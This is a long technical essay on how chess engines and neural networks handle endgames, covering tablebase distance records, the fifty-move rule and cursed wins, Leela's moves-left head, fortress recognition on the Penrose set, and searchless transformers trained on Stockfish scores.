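ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* (2022) gives the figures for five to eight pieces. It lists 115 moves as the five-piece record, but it also lists queen against rook as the four-piece record, and that ending never takes more than 35 moves to mate. The 115 is therefore safer to treat as a minimum. The eight-piece figure of 584 comes from Marc Bourzutschky's work on pawnless endings. It was a surprisingly small increase, because people had speculated that eight pieces would produce wins of more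 than 1,000 moves.

Bourzutschky measures distance to conversion (DTC) because a few captures or promotions at the start can inflate the distance to mate. In the 549-move win, White's pawn promotes to a knight after six moves, and the hard part of the ending begins there. Similarly, in the four-piece record, the pawn promotes to a queen, which then needs most of the 43 moves to beat the rook.

In May 2006, Bourzutschky and Yakov Konoval found the longest win with queen and knight against rook, bishop and knight. White needs 517 moves to win the rook. *An ultimate Steel King* (2006), a page of an online chess diary, prints the whole line. The line begins with a rook check from d7, and White's king reaches b8 on move 13. The king is on b1 at move 49, h7 at move 89 and a1 at move 172. On move 316 it is back on b8, with some 200 moves left. White's queen finally takes the rook on g5.

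People usually win endgames by pursuing smaller goals, such as driving the king to the edge of the board or winning a pawn. Nobody seems to have found such goals in this line. In a 330-move win that the same two researchers found earlier that year, White's knight stays on d2 for 76 moves and later on f2 for another 54. The diary calls the play incomprehensible. A tablebase does not explain it, because it stores only how far each position is from the end.

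People may have missed a principle, but a network would have trouble learning it from self-play games. These games follow the fifty-move rule, so even a perfectly played 517-move win would enter the training data as a draw.

### Cursed wins

A cursed win is a position that would be won without the fifty-move rule but is drawn under it. For the other player, the same position is a blessed loss. The manual for the python-chess programming library, *Syzygy endgame tablebase probing*, therefore lists five results instead of three: 2 for a win, 1 for a cursed win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a blessed loss and −2 for a loss.

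A position that niklasf posted in the forum thread *Syzygy probing code* shows the difference. White has a king on h6 and pawns on e6 and g5, Black has a king on b6 and a pawn on d3, and Black is to move. Without the fifty-move rule, all nine legal moves lose. With it, Kc6 and Kc7 draw and the other seven still lose. After the best defence, the next capture or pawn move is only a few plies away, so the fifty moves must run out later in the ending, probably after both sides have promoted.

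The result also depends on which rules apply. In 1988, FIDE, the world chess federation, allowed seventy-five moves in six types of ending, including two bishops against a knight and two knights against a pawn, because tablebases had shown that fifty were too few. It withdrew the exceptions in 1992. Since 2014, players in international correspondence chess have been able to claim tablebase wins, and the fifty-move rule does not apply to those claims.

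No three- or four-piece win takes fifty moves, so the fifty-move rule cannot affect Haque's main error counts if the half-move clock starts at zero.

### The same diagram, won or drawn

A diagram shows where the pieces stand but not the half-move clock, which can decide the result. In *Syzygy probing code*, Ronald de Man, posting as syzygy, gives an example in which the clock stands at 94 plies and White has a win with the next capture or pawn move 6 plies away. White's best move brings the clock to 95 and leaves 5 more plies, which is just in time because 95 + 5 = 100. A slower move that leaves 6 plies is too late to win, because 95 + 6 = 101.

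Both moves would win with the clock at zero, but neither would with the clock at 96. A slow winning move that Haque counts as correct can therefore be a move error late in a real game. A single ply matters here, but the distances in the Syzygy tables can be off by one because they are stored in pairs to save space. In de Man's example, the table gives 5 plies when the true distance is 6.

DTM and DTZ can recommend different moves even in simple positions. With White's king on b6 and queen on c2, Black's king on b8 and rook on d1, and White to move, the shortest mate starts with a queen check on c7. Black's king has to go to a8, and the queen mates on a7, so the DTM is 3 plies. If White follows DTZ instead, the queen takes the rook immediately, because that resets the clock after one ply. Black's king then goes to c8, White makes a waiting move with the queen along the d-file, the king has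 to return to b8, and the queen mates on d8, one move later than in the shortest line.

In a long win, the choice of metric can turn the win into a draw. The quickest mate may include more than fifty moves without a capture or pawn move, while a slower win resets the move count in time. In *longest 6-man EGTB win*, Osterlund (2019) quotes De Man's warning that, for this reason, mate distances computed without the fifty-move rule are unreliable once they exceed fifty moves.

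### The deepest win in KQRkq

Haque tested the strong T60 network on a KQRkq position with a DTM of 131 plies, or 66 moves. White has a king on b2, a queen on a8 and a rook on a2. Black has a king on c7 and a queen on d2, which gives check. Of White's four legal moves, Kb3 and Kb1 win, Ka3 draws, and Ka1 loses.

Both heads rated the move to b3 highest. Lc0 chose this move from the first simulations, and the move's average value stayed highest throughout the search. The losing move allows Black to mate at once with the queen on c1. The search visited it only twice. On the second visit, after 1,276 simulations in total, the search reached a finished game and the losing move's average value dropped sharply.

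The ending has a win two plies deeper than this one, which Haque calls the deepest. With White's king on a1 and Black's queen on d1, White's only legal move is Kb2, and Black's queen check on d2 then produces the test position. Haque's filter would have removed the deeper position because it has only one legal move. The win in the test position may also be cursed. There are no pawns, so only a capture can reset the clock, and a DTM of 131 does not show when the first capture comes.

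The test is weak evidence that Leela can win this ending. Two of the four moves win, so a player choosing at random would pass half the time. A distant mate also doesn't necessarily make the next move hard to find. Lc0 needed more than 80,000 simulations to settle on a winning move in the KQRkq position described earlier, where the decision depth was only 43.

After the king moves to b3, White still has 65 moves to find. The raw policy erred in 1.14% of the won KQRkq positions in Haque's sample. If each of the 66 moves carried that risk independently, the chance of at least one error would be about 53%. At 1,600 simulations, the error rate was 0.011%, which lowers that chance to about 0.7%. The real risk with search is probably higher, because search errors in KQRkq tended to be more common at greater depths.

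Long wins differ in how much inaccuracy they allow. ChessBase's *Just one of 17,823,400,766 positions* (2002) says that in the 262-move win the slightest inaccuracy usually leads to an immediate draw. The 517-move line seems more tolerant, since the diary marks only about 60 of White's moves as the only ones that win. Even so, a player with a 99% chance of finding each of these moves would find them all only about 55% of the time.

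### Winning without progress

An engine can also fail to win before the fifty-move counter runs out, even if no single move is an error. The values that guide Leela's search measure how likely a win is, not how soon it will come. A mate in three and a mate in sixty both have a theoretical value of 1. If the value head gives 0.998 after one move and 0.997 after another, the difference may be noise, and the engine can move from one winning position to another without getting closer to mate. DeepMind's searchless chess model has a similar problem.

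Self-play does little to correct aimless play in won endgames. If one side plays aimlessly for forty moves and then mates, the game is still recorded as a win, and every position in it gets the same training target as in a quick mate. Training penalizes aimless play only when the game ends in a draw. The half-move clock is therefore an important input, because it lets the value head lower its estimate as the fifty-move draw approaches.

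Leela's early networks trained without the fifty-move counter because it was in the wrong place in the training data. The Leela Chess Zero project announced the bug on its blog in 2018, with the second release candidate of version 0.17. Search could still detect a fifty-move draw within its tree, but the value head could not learn that one was getting close. On 14 September 2018, a forum user called Nay Lin Tun noted that the bug had affected almost all the training of the network then playing in the Chess.com Computer Chess Championship.

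A game from 8 May 2020 is an extreme example of wandering. Oliver Brausch, who wrote the engine OliThink, ran the game on a home computer and posted it in the thread by MikeGL and muxecoid. Lc0 0.24.1, playing White against Stockfish 11, reached an ending with a knight and pawn against a bare king. It could have promoted to a queen on move 129, but it moved its king and knight around for six moves and then promoted to a rook. On move 143 it let Black's king capture the knight.

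The last capture left Lc0 with a king and rook against a king, an ending that takes at most 16 moves to win with correct play. Lc0 took 49, giving mate on move 192. That was 97 plies after the capture, just inside the fifty-move rule's limit of 100 plies. None of Lc0's moves in this ending counted as a move error, because the position stayed won throughout.

Lc0's scores fell from +69.56 pawns on move 144 to +6.95 on move 183, although Stockfish reported a forced mate the whole time. This suggests that the network was responding to the fifty-move count. Lc0 then drove the king to the edge and gave mate. Brausch had noticed the same pattern in other games, where Leela gave pieces away and played properly only when a draw under the fifty-move rule was near. The Lc0 game was a single fast game on home hardware, so it doesn't show how common the problem was.

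### The moves-left head

A few days before that game, Leela's developers had released a version of the engine designed to reduce this kind of play. Leela Chess Zero's *Lc0 v0.25 has been released* (2020) announced support for a third output, the moves-left head, which predicts how much longer the game will last. The developers hoped the search could use this prediction to win faster. They also hoped that using it in training games would teach new networks to avoid "shuffling" even without help from the search. They planned to use it to improve time management and to show the estimate to users as well.

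According to Leela Chess Zero's description of the network, the head outputs a single non-negative number. It estimates the number of plies left in a self-play game, not DTM. If self-play games in some ending usually include many moves that make no progress, a well-trained head will predict a long game even when mate is near.

Leela Chess Zero's *Engine parameters* describes how the search uses this number. When the average value Q is above 0.80 or below −0.80, a move gets a bonus for shortening a win or prolonging a loss. For a win, the published settings amount to

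bonus = min(slope × Δ, 0.03) × (1.65·Q − 0.65·Q²)

Here Δ is the number of plies by which the move is expected to shorten the game, and Q is the average value of the position before the move. The second factor is close to 1 when Q is close to 1. The manual gives the default slope as 0.00, which would switch the bonus off, but it prints all such numbers to two decimal places. The true default is probably 0.0027, the slope in Leela Chess Zero's settings for the TCEC tournament.

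With that slope, a move that shortens the expected game length by 10 plies gets a bonus of about 0.027. Suppose this move has an average value of 0.975, while another has an average of 0.990 and leaves the expected length unchanged. The bonus raises the first move's total to about 1.002, so it now receives the next simulation if the two exploration terms are equal.

The bonus reaches its cap at about 11 plies. It can decide between moves that the value head rates almost equally, but it is too small to favour a move rated much lower, which limits the damage if the length estimate is wrong. The bonus cannot help with wins that the value head scores below the 0.80 threshold. In the pawn race described earlier, the value head's estimate after the winning move was only about 0.1.

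Haque's error counts do not penalise slow wins, so they cannot measure how well the moves-left head works. Haque left moves that lengthen a win for future study.

### Missed wins and newer networks

Well-documented games in which Leela failed to convert a tablebase win are hard to find. One possible case is its game against the engine Pedone in the Chess.com championship of September 2018, which ended in the drawn rook-and-pawn position described earlier. Muxecoid believed that Leela had missed a win shortly before, when it had a rook and a minor piece (a bishop or knight) against two minor pieces, but did not give the exact position. With the kings and the a-pawn, there were seven pieces on the board, so anyone with the game record could check the claim in a seven-piece tablebase.

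Another user warns in the forum thread *Endgame analysis* that T60 networks can throw away a win when they have many winning moves to choose from. This fits the explanation above, but the post includes no game or position to check.

There is even less evidence about newer networks. Steve, a correspondence grandmaster who analyses with BT4-spsa-1740, considers Leela at least as good as Stockfish in general but finds alpha-beta engines superior in endgames. His impression does not distinguish long wins from other endgames or show how much tablebases contributed to the difference.

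Nobody appears to have published a test of BT4 on long tablebase wins. Such a test could start from won positions in an ending such as two bishops against a knight, with the fifty-move clock at zero, and have the network play them out against a tablebase defence. It would need to record separately the games where a single move threw away the win while the clock was still low and the games where a series of slow moves used up the fifty moves. The moves-left head should reduce the second kind of failure but would do little about the first.

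## Fortresses

In a fortress, the side with more material cannot break the defence, so the position is drawn, yet engines often go on scoring it as a win. Small drawn endings, such as the one with the wrong-coloured bishop, work the same way. Engines also fail to make progress in some long wins because their moves wander, but those positions can be won. Many fortresses have too many pieces for a tablebase, so the claim that they are drawn rests on a human proof, expert analysis or the result of a game.

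### Why searching deeper does not help

Search normally corrects a bad estimate by reaching positions that are easier to judge. In the pawn race described earlier, Lc0 eventually found positions that its value head rated above 0.99. In a fortress, however, the attacker keeps its extra pieces, so each new position gets about the same high estimate as the one before, and the average hardly changes. Giving material back may lead to an obvious draw, but the search avoids those lines because they score worse. Otherwise, the first certain result is a draw by repetition or under the fifty-move rule. An attacker with a few free pieces can put off repetition for a long time. The fifty-move draw can be 100 plies away, and every spare pawn move restarts the count.

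*Detecting Fortresses in Chess* (Guid and Bratko, 2012) showed this effect in the alpha-beta engines of the time. One example is from a 1970 game between Arshak Petrosian and László Hazai, in which Black offered a queen on b6 that White's knight could take. According to the chess trainer Mark Dvoretsky, White could have won with a slow plan against the pawn on a5, but taking the queen only draws. Black recaptures and then closes the kingside with pawn moves, so White's queen cannot get in. The leading engines all chose the capture, which is a move error if Dvoretsky's analysis is right. In the resulting fortress, the engine Rybka put White's advantage between 6.74 and 6.80 pawns at every search depth from 2 to 20 plies.

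Guid and Bratko propose detecting fortresses by checking whether an engine's score levels off as it searches deeper. In a won position, the score should rise as the search gets closer to the win. They tested the idea on twelve positions that Dvoretsky had identified as fortresses, and the scores of the engines Rybka and Houdini levelled off in all twelve.

Their own examples show that a flat score doesn't prove a draw. In one position, White's score stayed flat up to a depth of 20 plies, but White could win by sacrificing two of the three remaining pawns. Rybka did not recommend the first sacrifice even at 30 plies. It found the move, at 17 plies, only when set to calculate an exact score for every legal move. At depths of 4 plies or more, an older version of Rybka scored every won position with king and rook against king as 4.92. At 10 plies, it failed to win 19 of 100 such games.

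### A fortress that the tablebase settles

Rogozenco gives a five-piece example in *The fortress*. White has a king on g5, a bishop on e3 and a pawn on h6, Black has a king on g8 and a pawn on h7, and White is to move. The position is a theoretical draw, although White is a bishop ahead and has the right-coloured bishop, which controls the promotion square h8. The bishop cannot attack Black's pawn, which stands on a light square and keeps White's king off g6. White's king would have to reach g7 to win the pawn, and Black prevents this by keeping the king close to g8, another square the bishop cannot cover.

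Black can still go wrong. With White's king on f6 and bishop on e5, Black's king on g8 has two legal moves. Moving to f8 draws, but moving to h8 allows White's king to go to f7, with mate by discovered check from the bishop.

White wins if Black's king starts on d7 instead of g8. White's king goes to g7 by way of f6 and takes the pawn on h7, and the bishop then helps the last pawn promote. The two starting positions differ only in the square of one king, so a network that rates one a draw and the other a win must be using more than a count of the pieces. Nobody appears to have published a test of networks on such pairs, though tablebases could supply thousands of them and each position would need only one pass through the network.

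### A fortress with a short proof

The physicist Roger Penrose proposed a position with 17 pieces, far too many for any tablebase. White has a king on e2 and pawns on a2, b3, c4 and c6. Black has a king on a6, a queen on a5, rooks on a4 and b5, bishops on e5, f4 and g3, and pawns on a3, a7, b4, b6 and c5. White is to move.

Black's king, queen, rooks and pawns have no legal moves, because they block one another and White's pawns shut them in. Only the three bishops can move, and they are confined to dark squares. White's pawns all stand on light squares, so the bishops can never attack them. White's king is also on a light square and can always move diagonally to another, where the bishops cannot check it. White can therefore keep moving the king until the game is drawn.

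White cannot make progress either, because the bishops guard c7 and the pawn on c6 cannot safely advance. White has seven legal moves. The four king moves keep the draw, but capturing either rook or pushing the c-pawn frees Black's pieces and loses.

This argument takes a person a minute or two and doesn't depend on how many dark-squared bishops Black has. An engine that evaluates positions one at a time can't use it directly.

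### Fifty-three positions for AlphaZero

DeepMind's *Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023) tested AlphaZero on 53 positions called the Penrose set. The set contains Penrose's position, a second one based on a similar idea, variations on both, and several fortresses and other blocked positions. The correct answers are human judgements. Only one position has few enough pieces for the seven-piece tablebase. It is a 1953 study by P. Pechenkin with two knights and a pawn against a queen and a pawn.

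The test measures errors in the program's evaluation of a position, not its choice of move. After a search, the evaluation had to be within 0.25 of the correct value, on a scale from 0 (a loss) to 1 (a win). Puzzles have no previous moves, so the researchers trained this version of AlphaZero with past positions randomly removed from its input 20% of the time.

They compared it with AZ_db, a single network that can play as any of ten players, depending on an extra input. The first player is trained only to win, while the others are also rewarded for placing their pieces differently from one another. The table shows how many positions each program solved with a short search and a long one. The two DeepMind programs ran 1 million simulations in the short search and 100 million in the long one, while the other programs searched for 2 minutes and 20 minutes.

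| Program | Short search | Long search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 40.9% | 45.3% |
| AZ_db, first player | 40.9% | 50.3% |
| AZ_db, one player chosen without knowing the answer | 41.5% | 49.7% |
| AZ_db, at least one player correct | 43.4% | 54.7% |
| Stockfish 8 | 30.4% | 32.2% |
| Stockfish 15 | 42.3% | 56.6% |
| Crystal 4.1 | 54.5% | 58.5% |

Crystal, a version of Stockfish with added code for detecting fortresses, did best in both tests. Searching 100 times as many positions let AlphaZero solve only two or three more of the 53 test positions. The AZ_db team as a whole solved both of Penrose's own positions, which AlphaZero did not. But the team's first player solved only about three more positions than AlphaZero, and each had a single full training run, so another run could easily have changed the order.

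According to the published answers, 46 of the positions are draws, 5 are wins and 2 are losses for the side to move. A program that called every position a draw would score 87%, so none of these scores is high for this set. The engines' low scores therefore show a strong tendency to evaluate drawn positions as won or lost, but a high score would not prove that a program can tell a fortress from a position that only resembles one.

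### Adding or moving one piece

The variations test whether a judgement still holds after a small change to the position. In Penrose's second position, White has a king on a1 and five pawns against a knight, three bishops and five pawns. Most of Black's pieces are again shut in, but the bishop on e6 is free. Without that bishop, White wins by walking the king across the board, taking two pawns and promoting a pawn. If Black's bishop on c8 is removed instead, the neighbouring pieces can get out, and White loses.

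The paper gives total scores for AlphaZero and AZ_db but not their evaluation of each variation. Its comments on individual positions describe a browser version of Stockfish running below full strength. They show how its judgement changed across variations of the original Penrose position, all of which the researchers consider drawn:

| Black's material compared with the original | Stockfish's judgement |
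|---|---|
| One bishop instead of three | Right |
| Two bishops instead of three | Wrong |
| One bishop, plus pawns on f4, f5 and f6 | Right |
| The same, plus a pawn on f7 | Wrong |
| A rook instead of the queen, with two or three bishops | Wrong |
| A rook instead of the queen, with one bishop | Right |

The researchers suggest that Stockfish misjudges fortresses once the material advantage passes a threshold. This fits most of the table, but two bishops are worth about as much as one bishop and three pawns by the usual count, and Stockfish misjudged only the position with two bishops. Moving White's king to d5 in the original position made Stockfish's score even worse for White, although the position was still a draw.

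The paper shows detailed outputs for both of Penrose's own positions from a version of AlphaZero trained for less than a day instead of a week. In the second position, White has two legal moves, and both draw. The value head predicted a win for White after either move, but search corrected this to a draw. In the original position, the policy head gave every legal move the same probability. The value head predicted a win for White, and search changed this to a loss, which is also wrong.

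The value head favoured White, which is strange because White has only pawns against several pieces, and a network that overrated material would favour Black. The plots may show each value from the point of view of the opponent, who moves next. If so, the value head was overrating Black's extra material.

### What training on fortresses changes

The same briefly trained AlphaZero solved only 3.64% of the Penrose set with 1 million simulations. That is 2 out of 55 positions, although the published set has 53. The paper labels the 40.9% in the table above as the result of full training with the same amount of search, but doesn't explain the large gap.

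The researchers then started half of AlphaZero's training games from the Penrose set and a second set of hard puzzles, without giving it the answers. It then solved 51 of the 53 positions. For the last two, they also started games with the half-move clock at values up to 80, so that the fifty-move draw came sooner. With this and two other changes to the training games, AlphaZero solved all 53.

Fortresses differ from the drawn endings in which a value head may learn too high a value because self-play defenders make mistakes. A fortress is often easy to defend, since almost any waiting move will do. Self-play games from one therefore mostly end in draws, and the training target is close to the theoretical value. AlphaZero's error before this training probably came from having seen too few similar positions, which is also the researchers' explanation.

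Solving the positions used in training does not show that AlphaZero had learned to recognise fortresses. In two further experiments, the researchers trained AlphaZero on 36 of the positions and tested it on the other 17. When they split the set at random, AlphaZero solved 15 of the 17. However, many of the test positions in this split were closely related to training positions, and calling every position a draw would also have solved about 15.

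The second split is more informative. The researchers held out the original Penrose position and its 16 variations and trained AlphaZero on everything else, including the second Penrose position. AlphaZero solved 2 of the 17 held-out positions. Fifteen of them are draws, so it hadn't even learned to evaluate locked positions as draws. Its training on other fortresses did not transfer to these positions.

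These positions are an extreme test. Three dark-squared bishops can appear in a game only after two pawns have promoted to bishops, which almost never happens. In another blocked position, White has nine light-squared bishops and three pawns. No legal game can reach it, because promoting the five missing pawns would give White at most six light-squared bishops. A network could fail here because of the strange material and still recognise the fortresses that occur in ordinary play.

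### A fortress from a game with Stockfish

*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, by Daniel Monroe and Philip Chalmers, contains the best-known example in favour of neural networks, a game between Leela and Stockfish from the 23rd Computer Chess Championship. Leela was losing but built a fortress and drew. Monroe and Chalmers gave a position from this game to their largest network, which has about 240 million parameters and did not use search.

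The network's policy head assigned a 92.8% probability to moving the king to g7, reportedly the only drawing move. Its value head estimated the chances at 2.2% for a win, 76.3% for a draw and 21.5% for a loss. Stockfish scored the position at +7 for its own side after searching 11 billion positions, and its score stayed above +3 for more than 100 moves. A score of +3 corresponds roughly to a winning chance of over 99%. A network trained to copy Stockfish's scores would also learn this mistake.

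Here the evidence for a draw is the result of the game and the paper's assessment. Stockfish failed to break through in more than 100 moves, which makes a draw very likely but does not prove it. If the position is drawn, the network's expected score of 0.40 is close to the correct 0.5 and would pass the DeepMind test, but the network still gave Black, the defender, more than a one-in-five chance of losing.

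Monroe and Chalmers chose the position because it shows a strength of their network. They do not report how often the network recognises fortresses or mistakes other positions for them, so its error rate could still be high. The game also came from a network of similar design that they had trained themselves. Leela could aim for the fortress only if its evaluation gave the fortress some chance of holding, so games of this kind favour positions that such networks evaluate well.

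In a second position from the same paper, Black can push a pawn to b4 and trap White's rook on b3. The network gave this move a probability of 37%, the highest of any move, and rated the position at 40.3% for a Black win and 54.1% for a draw. When the researchers removed White's pawn from b2, the rook could no longer be trapped. The probability of the pawn push fell to 4.76%, and the chance of a Black win fell to 17.1%, even though Black was now better off in material. The network was clearly responding to the trapped rook and not just to material. However, a trapped piece is only one element of a fortress, and the researchers picked this position too.

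Leela found another fortress against Stockfish in April 2025, according to The Spectator Australia's chess column. Leela, playing Black, gave up its queen on f5 on move 47 and closed the position so that White's queen and rooks could not break through. Stockfish had evaluated the position before the sacrifice as practically won. The column calls the result a fortress on the basis of human judgement and doesn't give Leela's evaluation. Leela was also using search, so the game cannot show how its network alone would have evaluated the position.

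### General recognition or familiar patterns

The only systematic fortress test of Leela described in detail is from 2021. According to *Diversifying AI*, the grandmaster Hedinn Steingrimsson collected fortresses, added or removed pieces, and ran several Leela networks on them. Even the best network did not solve all of them with 1 million simulations. Often the search barely explored the right move, and Steingrimsson got better results by considering several of the engine's top moves instead of one. In other cases Leela played the right move but misevaluated the position, an error that counting only correct moves would have missed.

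The design of the value head may also matter. *Representation Matters for Mastering Chess* (2023) credits Steingrimsson with showing that separate win, draw and loss outputs improve results on the fortress dataset. Unlike a single value of 0, these outputs can mark a position as a certain draw.

No fortress test set for BT4 or another current network appears to have come out in 2025 or 2026. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, tested a 270-million-parameter transformer on unfamiliar positions, but their aim was to see whether it had learned the rules of chess. Monroe and colleagues report that their Leela transformer solves 97.2% of a standard puzzle set when it picks moves by value, and they suggest that new tests may be needed. A fortress set would be a good candidate because fortresses, unlike tactical puzzles,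 can't be solved by finding a forcing line.

The evidence so far suggests that networks recognise fortresses similar to those in their training games, but that this ability weakens quickly as positions become less familiar. The strongest evidence is AlphaZero's score of 2 out of 17 on the held-out Penrose positions, although that network was convolutional and briefly trained, and the positions were very artificial. The transformer's response to the missing pawn on b2 shows that a newer network can detect a structural detail that outweighs material. It is still unknown whether it could do the same for a fortress unlike any in its training games.

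## Transformers that play without search

A searchless model's errors depend on its training data. Leela's networks learn values from game results, so a fortress that holds enters their data as a draw. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues instead trained a transformer to reproduce Stockfish's evaluations (*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, 2024). If Stockfish scores a drawn position as winning, the transformer is trained to do the same.

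### Learning from Stockfish's scores

Ruoss and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, started with 10 million games that people played on Lichess. Removing duplicates left about 530 million positions. Stockfish 16 then scored every legal move in each position, spending 50 milliseconds per move, which produced 15.3 billion scores.

The largest model has about 270 million parameters. Its input is one legal move and a 77-character description of the position, which includes the half-move clock but no earlier positions. It outputs a probability for each of 128 equal bins of winning chance from 0% to 100%. To choose a move, the program runs the model once for every legal move, averages the bin values weighted by their probabilities, and plays the move with the highest average.

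The teacher was well short of Stockfish's full strength. It had 50 milliseconds for each legal move and was rated 2711 in the researchers' own tournament, while Stockfish with 1.5 seconds for the whole position was rated 2935. The total time is about the same, but the teacher used most of it on bad moves.

### What the labels record

Stockfish gives its scores in centipawns, and Ruoss and colleagues convert a score s into a winning chance with a formula from Lichess:

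winning chance = 100% / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 · s))

When Stockfish finds a forced mate, the label is 100% whatever the mate's length. The top bin starts at 127/128, or about 99.2%. Solving the formula for that value gives s = ln(127) / 0.00368208, or about 1,316 centipawns, so every score above about +13.2 pawns falls in the same bin as a forced mate.

| Stockfish's output | Label | Bin, counted from 0% |
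|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 65 |
| +1 | 59.1% | 76 |
| +3 | 75.1% | 97 |
| +7 | 92.9% | 119 |
| +10 | 97.5% | 125 |
| +20 | 99.9% | 128 |
| Mate in 2 | 100% | 128 |
| Mate in 40 | 100% | 128 |

Training also spreads each label over the neighbouring bins, which may preserve a faint difference between +14 and +20, but it cannot separate two mates because both are labelled exactly 100%.

The rows for +3 and +7 show how drawn positions can be mislabeled. In the 2024 fortress game described earlier, Stockfish scored a probable draw at +7 and stayed above +3 for more than 100 moves. Lichess's formula would convert scores of +7 and +3 to labels of 93% and 75%, but the correct label for a draw is 50%. The error would be larger under the conversion mentioned with that game, where +3 already meant a winning chance of over 99%.

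The model's value error therefore has two parts:

prediction − theoretical value = (prediction − label) + (label − theoretical value)

A larger model or longer training can reduce the first bracket. The second bracket is Stockfish's own error, which a model that fits its labels perfectly reproduces in full. The 128 probabilities don't reduce this error, because they describe uncertainty about Stockfish's score, not about the game's result.

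Stockfish's labels are probably more accurate than self-play results in small endings with short tactical draws, and less accurate in fortresses. In the drawn queen-against-rook position described earlier, a self-play defender might overlook the stalemate trick, but even a 50-millisecond search should find it and return a score near zero. The labels are also likely to be weak in long wins. The model receives the half-move clock, but the label reflects a coming fifty-move draw only if Stockfish's short search reaches it.

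### Repetition and indecision

Ruoss and colleagues report two failures that come from evaluating each position in isolation. The first involves threefold repetition, the rule that a game is drawn when the same position occurs three times. Without the earlier positions, the model cannot detect that a move would complete the repetition. The researchers' program therefore checks for such moves before each turn and sets their value to 50%. This stops the model from accidentally repeating a won position a third time, but the model still cannot plan ahead to avoid a repetition that its opponent can force.

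The other failure is indecision in won positions. In a game against a human rated 2145, the smallest model, with 9 million parameters, could have mated in three moves by giving check with its knight on h6. It gave check on d6 instead, which mates in five. Neither move is a move error, and both have the same label. Ruoss and colleagues report that the model sometimes failed to win such positions and could even lose them, because each extra move is another chance for a mistake. Unlike Leela, it has no moves-left head to reduce the problem.

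The researchers used Stockfish to fix this. If the model rates all of its top five moves above 99%, the program checks this with Stockfish and then plays whichever of the five Stockfish ranks highest.

### What the Stockfish check does to the ratings

A winning chance of 99% corresponds to about +12.5 pawns. With a queen or rook against a bare king, most moves usually keep the win, so Stockfish would probably choose most of the moves leading to mate. The check therefore removes much of the aimless play, but it leaves errors in positions where few moves win. In the 131-ply KQRkq win described earlier, only two of the four legal moves win, so the model would have to choose without Stockfish.

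The 270-million-parameter model reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 against people and 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues describe the check as part of the set-up for these games, so Stockfish chose some of the moves behind both ratings. They do not report how many, and they give no rating without the check. The check very likely raised the ratings, but measuring by how much would require repeating the games without it. They also do not say whether the check was on in the engine tournament. The model's tournament rating is also 2299 because the researchers anchored the tournament scale to its Lichess rating against programs.

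One of the paper's explanations for the gap of almost 600 points between the model's ratings against people and against programs is that people resign lost positions, while programs play on and make the model prove the win. That would mean the model still lost points through indecision, even with the check. The paper's other explanations are that the two groups of opponents have incompatible rating scales and that programs punish tactical mistakes more severely, so the gap cannot be read as a measure of endgame play.

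### A rook given away

Two of the games that Ruoss and colleagues print reach positions covered by tablebases, although they discuss only earlier moves from both. In one, the 270-million-parameter model lost a piece to a tactical blunder on move 21. It was still a knight behind when seven pieces were left, and White won. The model drew the other game against a human. It appears to have played Black, since the paper's description of a pawn sacrifice fits Black's play. After White's 80th move, White had a king on f1, a bishop on f6, a knight on f4 and a pawn on h4 against Black's king on h6 and rook on a2. With only six pieces left, a tablebase could be used to check each of the model's remaining 54 moves.

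The model, playing Black, won the pawn on move 121 and the knight on move 129, which left it with a rook against a bishop. Four moves later, White had a king on c4 and a bishop on c5, and the model had a king on e4 and a rook on d3. The model moved its rook to c3 with check, White's king took it, and the game ended in a draw.

White's king was near the centre with the bishop beside it, so the position was almost certainly a draw even before the check. If so, giving up the rook was not a move error. It only ended the chance that the opponent would make a mistake, as when Leela gave up its queen in a drawn position. The paper does not give the model's estimates for its moves.

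The same model did better in another printed example, where it gave up two pawns because White's bishop could not stop one of its other pawns from promoting. Stockfish's analysis found the model's play optimal. The researchers chose all these games as illustrations, so the games cannot show how often the model plays endgames well.

### Leela's networks without search

Ruoss et al. and Monroe et al. both tested self-play networks without tree search, using policy play (the policy head's top move) and value play (the move the value head rates highest). The table shows the tournament ratings, with DeepMind's 270-million-parameter model fixed at 2299 in both tournaments.

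| Network | Policy play | Value play | Tournament |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, 2020 version | 1777 | 1992 | Ruoss and colleagues |
| Leela, T82 | 2292 | 2418 | Ruoss and colleagues |
| Leela, convolutional | 2096 | 2168 | Monroe and colleagues |
| Leela, transformer | 2374 | 2466 | Monroe and colleagues |

Ruoss and colleagues call T82 a convolutional network with 15 blocks and 768 filters. It was probably a transformer, since a later paper describes a T82 transformer with 15 layers of width 768. That would also explain why it did much better than the convolutional network in the other tournament.

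Value play is stronger for all four networks, by 72 to 215 points. Haque's counts of errors without search come from policy play, so value play might have made fewer. Haque's examples are mixed evidence for this, since the value head rates the winning check highest in the first queen ending but rates the drawing king move highest in the pawn race.

With value play, Leela's transformer is 167 points ahead of DeepMind's model, well outside the margin of error. With policy play, the lead is 75 points, which is less certain, but each move takes only about a fiftieth of the computation. These leads do not show that game results are better training targets than Stockfish's scores, because the networks also differ in design, training positions and input. Only Leela's input includes past positions and repetition markers. In early experiments, Monroe and colleagues found that the repetition markers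 and other extra inputs made no difference to performance, but they report no separate result for won endgames, where repetition should matter most. Neither tournament gives ratings or error rates for endgames.

### Late positions missing from training

Mészáros and colleagues trained another 270-million-parameter transformer on DeepMind's data, this time to copy Stockfish's best move. They first removed about 2.5 million positions that can only arise after a promotion, such as those with three white queens or two bishops of one side on the same colour. They tested the model on 1,000 positions of each kind, mostly from late in real games.

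Its moves were legal in about 97% of these positions, although the program did not restrict it to legal moves. They matched Stockfish 17's first choice in about 30% of these positions, compared with 56% in ordinary ones. The 56% is better than it looks, because Stockfish 17 itself matched the original labels only 63% of the time in a sample of 100 ordinary positions.

Any move other than Stockfish's first choice counts as a miss, even though many moves win when several queens are on the board, so the drop to 30% does not show that the model threw away wins. In about a third of the positions with extra pieces, the player to move had fewer than five legal moves. Many of those positions were probably already lost, so no move could have made the result worse. When several moves were tied at 100%, the training data arbitrarily labelled one of them as best, and the model learned to copy that choice.

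Puzzles are a better test because they usually have only one good move. The missing positions made little difference to the model's puzzle results. It found the first move in 67.7% of puzzles with the unfamiliar material and 70.5% of ordinary ones. It found the whole solution in 54.7% and 58.8%, respectively.

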